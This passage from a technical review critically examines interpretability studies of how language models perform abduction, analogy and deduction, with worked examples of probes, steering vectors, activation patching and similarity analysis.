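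A fixed preference would produce this total. If a model gives the broader category 70% of the time whatever the evidence, it gets 70% of the two-hop problems and 30% of the one-hop problems right. A model that always followed the evidence would have a total of 200%. More generally, if every answer is one of the two categories:

one-hop accuracy + two-hop accuracy − 100% = how much more often the model gives the broader category when it is right than when it is wrong

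If the total is 100%, this difference is zero, so the evidence has no overall effect on which level the model picks. However, the equation fails if the model gives other answers. For example, a model that got half of each kind right and named nonexistent categories in the rest would also total 100%, although it never confused the two levels.

In DeepSeek-V3, successes on two-hop problems had a 73% overlap with failures on one-hop problems. This fits a preference for the broader category, but it needs a baseline. If the model fails 73% of one-hop problems overall, the same overlap would be expected by chance.

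To test for a fixed preference, a researcher could write pairs of problems with the same categories and nearly the same wording, changing only the observations that determine the best level. If the model's answers changed with the evidence, a fixed preference couldn't be the whole explanation. The researcher should record every wrong answer and vary the order of the categories, since a model might tend to choose whichever comes last. Adding a third level would show whether the model favours one particular category or whichever is broadest.

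In the same experiment, a probe of a model's activations could predict something about the answer as early as layer 8, but patching early layers barely changed the answer. The model may not use the information that the probe found, or the preference may be spread over many components. If the preference is real, researchers who trace only the two-hop successes could mistake the components behind it for a circuit for abduction.

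### The missing circuit for abduction

No published study seems to have traced a circuit for abduction in as much detail as researchers have for deduction or sameness rules. Salimi and colleagues, who surveyed research published up to February 2026, list limited mechanistic understanding of abduction among the field's critical gaps.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns models that learn descriptions of fictional chatbots in training and later identify a chatbot from examples of its behaviour. There are two possible explanations, both untested. The model may infer a description from the behaviour (abduction) and then use it to find the name (deduction). Or training may give each name and its descriptions similar internal representations, so that activating a description also activates the name. In both cases the description would become active before the name, so detecting that order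 wouldn't show which explanation is right.

A circuit study would need closely matched problems, and Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, have written some. As Peirce did with his beans, they turned deductions into abductions by swapping a premise with the conclusion. In one abduction, the model reads that all things that were in the bag are white and that these balls are white, and has to choose the hypothesis that the balls were in the bag. There are 216 problems of each type, with the same vocabulary. The models tested are now old, but most did worse on abduction:

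| Model | Examples in prompt | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 42% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 29% | 96% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 | 37% | 53% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8 | 75% | 85% |

Half of the abduction problems had no good explanation among the options, so the right answer was "neither". Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got none of these right. One such problem would be "All white things were in the bag. These balls are white." It follows that the balls were in the bag, but this doesn't explain why they are white. All of the "neither" problems had a valid deduction like this among the wrong options. GPT-4 may have drawn the deduction instead of looking for an explanation, but the overall scores aren't enough to confirm that.

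A researcher who traced the attention heads behind such answers might find that abduction and deduction share a circuit only because the model was doing deduction both times. The researcher should first choose a model that can reject valid deductions that explain nothing, and then patch activations between the matched problems. Llama-3-70B came closest, answering 63% of the "neither" problems correctly after eight examples. The researcher would still need a comparison task, because a model could get from "white" to "in the bag" by looking up the rule in reverse.

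## Tracing the circuits behind analogy

Researchers define analogy in two ways. Gentner defines it as carrying relations from one system to another, even if the things being paired don't look alike. Under a looser definition, analogy is the inference that two things that share some properties probably share another. Two papers from 2026 explain how a transformer could learn analogy, each using a different one of these definitions.

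### Matching two sets of entities

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on two sets of entities with the same relations. A small version might use two workplaces:

| Bakery | Garage |
|---|---|
| Ana hired Ben | Dee hired Eli |
| Ben trained Cal | Eli trained Fay |
| Cal drives Ana | Fay drives Dee |

In the real task, the entities and relations are arbitrary tokens, and every entity has a relation to every other entity in its set. The training data also includes some facts that link the sets, such as "Ana corresponds to Dee". A special token, the functor, stands for "corresponds to". The researchers leave out some of these links, such as Cal's, and test whether the model can work out from the relations that Cal corresponds to Fay. For comparison, they test composition, as in "Whom did the person Ana hired train?"

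The default model had one layer and one attention head. Minegishi and colleagues think it solves the analogies in two parts:

1. Training arranges the entities' vectors so that the two sets line up.
2. Given an entity followed by the functor, the attention head copies information about the entity to the functor's position. The residual stream adds this to the functor's own vector, which gives approximately the vector of the counterpart.

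If e_s is the source entity's vector, f the functor's and e_t the target's, then e_t ≈ e_s + f. For example, if Cal is at (2, 1) and the functor is (4, 0), Fay should be close to (6, 1). The same functor has to work for Ana and Ben, so each person must be about the same distance from their counterpart, in the same direction.

During training, attention from the functor to the source entity tended to rise before the model's answers improved. As the answers improved, the direction from source to target became more similar to the functor's vector.

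### Measuring alignment with Dirichlet energy

The researchers measured how closely the sets lined up with Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between linked items:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖², summed over all i and j

Here h_i is the vector of entity i, and A_ij is 1 if entities i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. Suppose a third workplace has a counterpart of Ana called Gus. Ana is then linked to both Dee and Gus, who have no link to each other:

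| | Ana | Dee | Gus | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 2 × (9 + 16) = 50 |
| After training | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 |

The sum counts each link in both directions, so the total is doubled. In the researchers' models, the energy fell substantially before analogies succeeded.

The similarity between the functor and the source-to-target direction is a better test of the proposed mechanism than low energy. Halving every vector would cut the energy to a quarter without improving their alignment. And if three people were each exactly (5, 0) away from their counterparts, adding (5, 0) would give the right answer every time, but the energy would still be 2 × 3 × 25 = 150.

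### Later than memorisation and composition

The models first memorised the training facts, then learned composition, and only later learned analogy. Learning analogy also depended more on the training conditions. Models still learned composition but not analogy under strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), or when many of the relations were removed from the training data. Models with vectors of 128 or 256 numbers were more likely to learn analogy than models with 64 or 512. With 1,000 relations, the models learned analogy and then gradually lost it, while the energy rose again. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that analogy relies on qualitatively different mechanisms from composition.

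But the composition test may have been too easy. By default, each set had 10 entities, or 90 ordered pairs, with relations drawn at random from 10,000, so almost every relation would have occurred only once per set. If "trained" occurs only once in the bakery, a model can answer "Whom did the person Ana hired train?" from the word "train" and the fact that Ana works there, without identifying Ben. This could explain why composition appeared so soon after memorisation.

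Rare relations also make the analogies easier. If Cal and Fay are the only people anyone trained, a model can match them by that label alone, without comparing the rest of the two workplaces. In Gentner's examples, though, a relation such as "revolves around" holds between many pairs. Analogy did not emerge when the researchers used only 100 relations, which made labels repeat more often. The small models may therefore have learned to match distinctive labels rather than whole structures.

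### Signs of the mechanism in pretrained models

Minegishi and colleagues next gave Gemma-2 models a prompt with two sets of numbered entities. Entity 1 had relation a to 2 and relation b to 3, while 6 had relation a to 4 and relation b to 7. The prompt paired 1 with 6 and asked for the counterpart of 3. The 2-billion-parameter model gave the right answer, 7, a probability of 0.74. The probability depended heavily on the notation. It was 0.27 in the original task's notation and 0.09 when the researchers removed the markers around the numbers.

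In both the 2B and 9B models, the energy between counterparts fell in the later layers as the probability of the right answer rose. Llama models showed the same trend, and so did Gemma-2-9B on E-KAR, a set of 868 word analogies.

The researchers acknowledge that several of their findings about the mechanism are mainly correlational. Later layers might bring all the entities closer together, so it would help to compare counterparts with mismatched pairs. The numbered prompt also allows a shortcut, because 3 and 7 are the only entities that come right after "b". Patching could test whether the alignment matters. If it does, moving 7's vector out of line with 3's should change the answer.

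### Analogy as shared features

*Feature Resemblance* uses the looser definition. In one of its examples, a model learns that people use both chairs and sofas for resting and that a sofa is furniture, and should conclude that a chair is furniture. The argument has four steps:

1. "Chair" and "sofa" start with unrelated vectors.
2. Training the model to answer "resting" for both pushes their internal features in the same direction.
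3. Training on "a sofa is furniture" connects the sofa's features to "furniture".
4. The chair now has nearly the same features, so the model answers "furniture" for it too.

A simplified calculation shows why the amount of each kind of training matters. Suppose each fact about resting adds one unit in one direction, and the fact about furniture adds one unit at right angles to it. If the model sees each resting fact k times as often as the furniture fact, the chair ends up at (k, 0) and the sofa at (k, 1). Their cosine similarity is k/√(k² + 1), which is 0.71 for k = 1 and 0.95 for k = 3. In the paper's one-layer model, the measured similarity at k = 3 was 0.92. The proof requires a large k, but trained models also succeeded with k = 1.

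The order of training also matters. If the model first learns that chairs are for resting and that sofas are furniture, nothing pushes their features together, and learning later that sofas are for resting doesn't help. In the proof, this follows partly from the assumption that the second phase of training changes only the final layer, so the features can't move. But the researchers found the same result in GPT-2 when they trained all its layers. Its analogies succeeded 0.7% of the time when the second similarity fact came last, compared with 100% when the furniture fact came last.

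The effect was weaker in pretrained models, which the researchers fine-tuned on everyday facts:

| Model | All facts together | Category fact last | Similarity fact last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

Some of the successes in the last column may come from prior knowledge, since these models have probably read that chairs are furniture. The evidence about features is weaker for the largest model. Its overall feature similarities differed less among the three conditions, and the expected order appeared when the researchers kept only the strongest 20% of certain activations.

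The theory assumes a single layer, two-token prompts and a linear step from features to answers. It also doesn't distinguish properties that should transfer from those that shouldn't. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five language models on facts about invented people. The training data gave two facts about some people, such as a city and a language, and only the first fact about others. The models then ranked ten possible answers for the missing fact, with 0 as the top rank and 4.5 as the average expected from guessing. The right answer's average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13 for cities and languages, and between 0.17 and 1.28 for an arbitrary pairing of sports with music. According to Gentner, people favour relations that belong to a connected system, but this kind of transfer needs only an association.

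### Two-hop questions as analogies

A two-hop question chains two facts. Jane Austen wrote *Persuasion* and was born in Hampshire, so the author of *Persuasion* was born in Hampshire. This looks like deduction, but *Feature Resemblance* treats it as an analogy in which Austen takes the place of the sofa:

| Step | Analogy | Two-hop question |
|---|---|---|
| First similarity fact | chair → resting | *Persuasion* → Austen |
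| Second similarity fact | sofa → resting | Austen → Austen |
| Further property | sofa → furniture | Austen → Hampshire |
| Conclusion | chair → furniture | *Persuasion* → Hampshire |

A training example such as "Austen → Austen" is called an identity bridge. A network trained from scratch doesn't automatically connect "Austen" as an answer with "Austen" as an input. GPT-2 answered 99.7% of two-hop questions correctly when its training included identity bridges and none when it didn't.

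However, these test questions contained only the starting item and the second relation, as in "*Persuasion*, birthplace". They left out the first relation, "author", so the model never had to distinguish the author's birthplace from the illustrator's. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, included both relations. Identity bridges still helped, but accuracy fell as the number of possible first relations rose from one to nine.

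Lin and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. The model associates *Persuasion* directly with Hampshire instead of going through Austen, and a direct association can't easily distinguish several routes. They found signs of the same shortcut in pretrained models after fine-tuning them on single facts. When a model answered a two-hop question correctly, it usually also gave the answer a higher probability when the prompt left out the first relation, for example by asking in which city a novel "was born". In the small models, stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights improved accuracy and made the internal state after "*Persuasion*, author" more similar to the state for "Austen", as real chaining would require.

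*Feature Resemblance* therefore groups two-hop reasoning with analogy, whereas Minegishi and colleagues separate composition from analogy. They disagree partly because Minegishi and colleagues trained their models on most of the two-hop questions, while the models in *Feature Resemblance* were trained on none. A researcher who traces a "deduction" circuit on two-hop questions should change the first relation and check that the answer changes too. Otherwise the circuit may only carry an association.

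### Proportional and story analogies

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) intervened in pretrained models while the models worked on proportional analogies, which have the form "A is to B as C is to D". For example, the correct completion of "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" is George Orwell. They kept only problems for which the model knew both facts and couldn't guess the answer from C alone.

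Stopping the last token from attending to "*Persuasion*" changed little, but blocking its attention to "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers had a much larger effect. The researchers also used the model to describe its own activations in words. Information about the individual entities was present whether the model succeeded or failed, but the relation ("author of") was much harder to recover when it failed.

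They then tried to repair the failures in two steps. First, they replaced the opening pair with one from a problem the model had solved. For the problems that remained wrong, they patched activations from the second entity into the word "as":

| | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Remaining errors fixed by patching | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
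| Fixed in total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models sometimes fail to extract the relation and sometimes extract it but fail to apply it. The patching figures are probably somewhat too high, because they come from whichever combination of layers worked best. Patching in activations from an unrelated entity would show how many errors an arbitrary disturbance can fix.

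For story analogies, the model had to choose between a story with the same structure as the original and a distractor with similar nouns. A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of story pair with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, but it could have done so by detecting the similar nouns. A more convincing measure counts pairs of tokens, one from each story, that are each other's closest match, such as "water" and "air" or "house" and "lungs". When the model answered correctly, the original had more of these matches with the analogous story, even though similar nouns should favour the distractor. When it answered incorrectly, the distractor matched better in most layers. The researchers didn't test whether altering this alignment would change the model's answer.

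### Whether one word covers two mechanisms

*Feature Resemblance* argues that its definition includes proportional analogies if each pair counts as a single object. The pairs "*Persuasion*, Austen" and "*1984*, Orwell" then share the property that the second item wrote the first. But the model has to represent that relation before the two pairs can resemble each other, and this is one of the steps where Lee and colleagues' models failed. Shared features can explain how a property transfers between similar things, but not how a model discovers that two relations are the same.

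The mechanisms in the two theoretical papers still both align counterparts and then reuse what the model has learned. In *Feature Resemblance*, the counterparts become almost identical, so a property of one carries over to the other. In Minegishi and colleagues' task, a constant displacement separates them, so the model can distinguish Cal from Fay. If that displacement shrank to zero, the counterparts would coincide, as they nearly do in *Feature Resemblance*.

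A better way to separate the two kinds of analogy is to use a task in which they lead to different answers. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Matching Object or Relation?* with models that process both images and text. They gave each model two sample images with the same made-up name, both showing, for example, a small, a large and a small shape. The model then had to choose which of two new images had that name. One repeated the pattern with new shapes, and the other reused the old shapes but broke the pattern.

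Early layers grouped the images by object. In the larger Qwen3.5 models, later layers grouped them by pattern, but no layer of the smallest model did. In Gemma-4-26B, the researchers patched individual heads and found one in layer 28 that favoured the matching pattern and one in layer 12 that favoured the matching objects. They conclude that two circuits compete to determine the answer.

The object head's role is less certain than the pattern head's. This model nearly always chose the pattern, so a head that weakens whichever answer is ahead would have the same effect as one that favours the objects. Disabling the object head in a model that usually matches objects would be a stronger test.

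The evidence for the pattern heads is better. Disabling the three strongest reduced Gemma-4-26B's direct answers to chance. It also harmed performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, more than disabling three random heads did. But when the model wrote out its reasoning first, it chose the pattern 100% of the time, even with those heads disabled. So even matching by relation can use more than one mechanism in the same model.

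## Comparing the categories by probes, directions and similarity

Circuits traced in different models with different methods are hard to compare. Some researchers have instead looked for several reasoning types in the activations of one model. Two such studies reached opposite conclusions. Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, concluded that deduction, induction and abduction have largely separate representations. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, concluded that a model reasons in much the same way whatever the type. Neither conclusion follows from the experiments, mainly because both studies took their examples of each reasoning type from a different dataset.

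### A direction for each type

Wang and Lei used these datasets:

- JustLogic, for deduction. The model reads some premises and judges whether a statement is true, false or uncertain.
- DEER, for induction. The model reads several facts and writes a general rule that covers them.
- ART, for abduction. The model reads two observations and chooses which of two hypotheses explains them better.

They wrote a strong and a weak prompt for each dataset. The strong deduction prompt, for example, listed argument forms such as modus ponens and asked for brief reasoning, and the weak one did neither. They kept the problems that a model solved with the strong prompt but not with the weak one, and averaged the model's activations over each answer. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the successful answers from the failed ones, and used its weights as the vector for that reasoning type.

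Adding each vector to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 13 improved its score on the matching dataset:

| | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token each time, unsteered | 48.95 | 26.36 | 32.27 |
| Most likely token each time, steered | 55.22 | 27.13 | 39.19 |
| Average of five random samples, unsteered | 47.45 | 24.25 | 39.01 |
| Average of five random samples, steered | 49.90 | 24.48 | 39.10 |

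The deduction and abduction scores are percentages of correct answers. The induction score measures how closely the model's rule matches the wording of a reference rule. Two other models, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B, gained between 0.5 and 2.1 points when they always chose the most likely token.

The vectors for different types were nearly at right angles to each other. Wang and Lei took this to suggest that the types rely on "distinct representational mechanisms".

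### Why near-zero cosines are weak evidence

The cosine measures how closely two vectors u and v point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors u and v is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space with many dimensions, almost any two random directions have a cosine near zero. If both vectors have length 1 and the axes are rotated so that u lies along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and v is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so this is 1/64, or about 0.016. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same formula to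 calibrate its cosines.

Vectors from real prompts often have low cosines too, even though they aren't random. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), a vector for warmth versus coldness had a median cosine of 0.163 with the vectors for 1,035 other concepts. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for six metacognitive states had an average cosine below 0.06 in all five models tested. The researchers also inferred that the states were independent, but when they compared average activations instead of probe weights, a single shared direction accounted for 68–97% of the variation. Whether the states looked separate depended partly on how the researchers built the vectors.

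Low cosines can also come from noise. Suppose two deduction vectors each consist of the same true direction plus independent noise of the same length as that direction. Their cosine will be only about 0.5, although they estimate the same thing, and more noise would lower it further.

We therefore need to know how similar two vectors for the *same* type are. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, made this comparison for a different property, whether a model recognises that a prompt is a test. Two directions computed from different halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995 when the wording of the contrasting prompts stayed the same, and 0.37 when it changed. Wang and Lei have one dataset per type, so they can't make the equivalent comparison. A cosine of 0.02 between deduction and induction would be informative about reasoning types if deduction vectors from syllogisms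 and from JustLogic had a cosine of, say, 0.6, but not if their cosine was also 0.02.

Two probes can have a low cosine similarity and still give similar scores. Cosine similarity weights every dimension equally, but a model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Suppose one probe has weights (1, 3, 0) and another has weights (1, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is only 0.1. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the others, that dimension dominates both scores and the probes mostly agree. Weighting each dimension by its variance raises the similarity to 100/(100 + 9), or about 0.92.

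In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this correction on probes for different kinds of truth, such as empirical, logical and fictional. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Wang and Lei used the ordinary cosine to compare probe weights, so their vectors could be more alike in practice than they look.

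Some evidence suggests that vectors with low cosine similarity can have similar effects when added to a model. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, used two methods to build vectors for traits such as formality. The vectors in each pair had cosine similarities from −0.54 to +0.32 but changed the models' output by similar amounts. This evidence is limited because two vectors that both had very little effect would also produce this result.

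### Success is not a type of reasoning

Each of Wang and Lei's vectors separates success from failure on one dataset, not deduction from other reasoning. A model might fail at JustLogic by answering "false" when the premises don't settle the answer, and at DEER by ignoring the template for the rule. The two vectors would then differ even if the same mechanism did the reasoning on both datasets.

The strong and weak prompts are also a problem. Only the strong deduction prompt asks for reasoning before the answer, so the deduction vector may partly encode "write out steps". Writing out steps would help with many tasks that have little to do with deduction.

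The results on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fit this explanation. Llama solved 76.3% of them without steering, 78.3% with the deduction vector, 78.2% with the abduction vector and 77.8% with the induction vector. These similar gains suggest a general aid to problem-solving more than three separate abilities, but GSM8K problems could also need all three types of reasoning. Applying every vector to every dataset would be more informative, but Wang and Lei don't report this test. The case for separate types would be much stronger if the deduction vector improved JustLogic by six points and DEER and ART by almost nothing, and the other vectors showed the same pattern on their own datasets.

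Two of their other results suggest that the three types of reasoning have something in common. They retrained the vectors with one penalty that pulled them towards each other and another that kept each close to features from its own dataset. The retrained vectors worked slightly better than the originals on all three datasets, which would be surprising if the types had nothing useful in common. They also used a sparse autoencoder to compare which features were most active on each dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was 0.60 for deduction and induction, 0.47 for deduction and abduction, and 0.44 for induction and abduction. Some similarity is expected, because any two sets of English answers would share some features.

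The abduction gains are doubtful for another reason. Each ART question offers two hypotheses, so guessing would score about 50%, yet the unsteered model scored 32%. Wang and Lei left out answers that never reached a choice, so those can't explain the low score. If the scoring missed many right answers, a vector could raise the score by changing only how the model phrases its choice. With random sampling, steering improved the score by only 0.09 percentage points, about one answer in a thousand.

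### Random directions as a control

A vector might help a model simply by disturbing it, since almost any change will turn some wrong answers into right ones. To check this, researchers can add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and see how often those vectors help as much.

*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) includes a control with random vectors. The researchers took reasoning vectors from a language model and added them to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also processes images. Its average accuracy was 66.6% without steering, 66.4% with random vectors and 68.3% with the reasoning vectors, so the direction of the vectors mattered. Wang and Lei report no such control, so it is unclear how much of their gain depends on the directions they found.

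Probes need a similar control. Noël shuffled the labels that defined his directions and scored the resulting directions in the same way as the real ones. In a reanalysis of one earlier study, the directions from shuffled labels reached 70–116% of the published scores, partly because researchers had taken the best score across many layers, and the best of many meaningless scores can be high by chance.

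### A probe that is always right

Sahoo and colleagues trained probes to name the reasoning type of a problem from Qwen3-14B's activations at the last token of the prompt. They used 250 problems of each type:

| Type | Dataset | Options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0, logic questions about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Induction | ARC-Challenge, science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
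| Abduction | αNLI, the same kind of problem as ART | 2 | 91.2% |

At layer 32 of 40, the probe was right 100% of the time. The problems also formed three clearly separate clusters. These results alone are not enough to conclude that the model represents the three types separately.

But a probe could get the same score by recognising the datasets. Each type came from one dataset, so the examples labelled deduction were exactly those from LogiQA. The datasets differ in subject, vocabulary and layout, and the model's activations are likely to reflect these differences. Removing αNLI, the only dataset with two options, didn't solve this problem, and the probe could still distinguish LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly.

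Sahoo and colleagues also report that a probe given only the number of options scored 33.3%. That figure is probably an error. Questions with two options are always abduction, and guessing between deduction and induction on the rest would be right half the time, so the probe should score about 67%.

To remove the effect of format, they used regression to predict each activation from its dataset, the number of options and the answer's length. They subtracted these predictions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the original separation was "entirely format-driven".

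### Why the correction had to bring the probe to chance

The drop would have happened however the model reasons. Consider just the dataset's identity. The best prediction a regression can make from it is the dataset's average activation. Write h for the activation on one problem and m for the average over all problems in its dataset:

- Subtracting the prediction leaves r = h − m.
- The average of r within a dataset is m − m = 0.
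- Each dataset contains all the problems of one type and no others, so the average of r is also 0 for deduction, for induction and for abduction.

A linear probe gives each problem a score that is a weighted sum of its activations, so a group's average score is the score of its average activation. If all three groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average score. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves more generally that when all classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores its input. With three groups of equal size, ignoring the input gives about 33% accuracy.

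Suppose the model had a component that really was much more active in deduction than in other reasoning:

| Type | Activation on three problems | Average | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Induction | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Abduction | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

Before the subtraction, this component identifies the type every time. Afterwards, the three rows are identical, so the subtraction has removed the evidence for a deduction mechanism along with any effect of format.

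The other two features don't change the argument. The dataset already determines the number of options. Including answer length changes individual predictions, but in an ordinary regression that includes the dataset's identity, the residuals still average zero within each dataset. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the estimates a little, so the averages were probably very close but not exactly equal.

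Among their limitations, they acknowledge that removing the dataset's identity may remove "genuine signal alongside format information", and they suggest removing only the number of options and the length. This wouldn't settle the question either, because the probe could still tell LogiQA from ARC by subject and vocabulary. Each reasoning type has only one dataset, so removing every difference between the datasets would also remove the difference in reasoning type.

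The study shows that 100% accuracy is no evidence of separate reasoning mechanisms when each reasoning type comes from its own dataset. It leaves open whether the separation comes only from format.

### The evidence for a uniform strategy

Sahoo and colleagues had two further reasons for thinking that the model uses largely the same strategy for every type. One came from comparing its written reasoning with a description they wrote of each type, such as applying a known rule to reach a necessary conclusion. They used the model's own activations to find the closest description to each answer. It matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

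The 42.5% agreement is about five standard errors above chance, since the standard error with 750 answers is √(⅓ × ⅔ / 750), or 1.7 percentage points. They call it only slightly above chance, but they also write in their method section that agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy. By that standard, the result is evidence against a uniform strategy.

The measure is too crude to be strong evidence either way. An answer about science might resemble the description of induction because of its vocabulary. It's also unclear how high the score would be if the model did adapt, because the researchers didn't test the measure on answers whose type of reasoning was already clear. They acknowledge that their descriptions may miss subtle differences.

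The other evidence came from steering. The researchers built a steering vector from two types and applied it while the model retried problems it had got wrong. It now solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the real one. The p-value counts these, plus one to avoid a result of zero:

p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

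This test used at most 15 problems. If there were 15, the real direction fixed 6 and the random ones fixed just under 5 on average. A test this small could easily miss a real effect. Even if the real direction had beaten all 20 random ones, p would have been 1/21, or 0.048. Sahoo and colleagues list the small sample as a limitation. They also note that they tested only one model, with extended thinking switched off, and that ARC questions may mix several types of reasoning.

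In this experiment, steering along random directions fixed almost a third of the model's errors, which is a good reason to want the same control for other steering results.

### Representational similarity in a small example

A probe tests for a boundary between labelled groups. Representational similarity analysis measures how similarly a model represents different problems, and whether type or format better explains the pattern.

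Take four problems: a deduction and an analogy that the model has to complete, and a deduction and an analogy with multiple-choice answers. For one attention head, a researcher calculates the cosine between its outputs on every pair. The results might look like this:

| | Deduction, completion | Deduction, choice | Analogy, completion | Analogy, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, completion | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
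| Deduction, choice | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Analogy, completion | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Analogy, choice | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |

The researcher then writes down what each theory predicts. If the head tracks reasoning type, the two deductions should be alike (1), as should the two analogies (1), and the other four pairs should be different (0). If it tracks format, the two completions should be alike, as should the two multiple-choice problems.

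To compare the theories, the researcher ranks the six pairs by similarity and correlates these ranks with each theory's predictions. For this head, the correlation is 0 for type and 0.83 for format. The highest possible score here is 0.83 because the predictions are all ones and zeros, so many of them are tied. The head's similarities are higher for problems with the same format and show no effect of type.

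### Concepts that survive a change of format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, used this method to look for heads that represent a relation, such as "is the opposite of", the same way in every format. They call this conceptual invariance. If f(x) is the model's representation of a prompt x, and t is a change that preserves the relation, such as translating the prompt, invariance means f(t(x)) = f(x).

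In two Llama-3.1 models, researchers selected the attention heads that best tracked the relation and added up their outputs to form a "concept vector". For opposites and categories, the average similarity was 0.8 between prompts in different languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

The method failed for "previous" and "next". The model represented "next" differently when it had to give the day after Monday than when it had to find the item after a marker in a row of letters or words. The representations grouped by familiar lists, or by whether the items were letters or words. The model seems to have no single representation for all the tasks that the word "next" covers, and the same could be true of "deduction".

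Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ran a larger study, *Causality ≠ Invariance*, which crossed seven relations with three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice in English. They wrote 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations and tested four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They compared two ways of choosing heads: similarity analysis for concept vectors, and activation patching for function vectors, which carry a task from the examples in a prompt to the answer.

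The two methods found mostly different heads. Depending on the model, their top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads. The concept vectors grouped prompts mainly by relation, but the function vectors grouped them mainly by format. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Wang and Lei found the same pattern between reasoning types, but here it can't be due to a difference in the relation.

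Opiełka and colleagues then tested what the vectors do. They gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts that mixed opposites with translations into French. In one example, the next word was "salty", and the model tended to translate it. They added a vector for opposites to push it towards "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
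|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The "su" is presumably the start of *sucré*, French for "sugary". The function vector carried over the language or layout of the prompts it came from, while the concept vector mostly carried the relation. Across all relations, function vectors usually had a larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed.

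Heads that represent a relation clearly may not matter most for the answer. The 2025 study found that a concept vector could be correct even when the model's answer was wrong. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) disabled heads in 17 models while the models completed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. Disabling the concept heads reduced accuracy by up to 20.7 points more than disabling random heads, compared with 42.6 points for the function-vector heads.

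In all of these tasks, a model has to continue a relation or pattern, so they don't compare deduction with analogy. But their design would work for that comparison, because the same relations appear in every format.

### A design that could decide

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that a probe trained to detect a category can respond to the category's usual format instead. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish test questions from ordinary users' requests. It worked almost perfectly until she rewrote users' requests in the format of test questions, and then it labelled 94.5% of them as tests. After she trained a new probe on tests and requests in both formats, the error rate fell to 7.2%.

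Even this improvement has two possible explanations. The new probe was trained on both formats, so it didn't have to generalise to a new one. The requests in both formats also came from the same collection of conversations, so the probe could have learned to recognise their topics.

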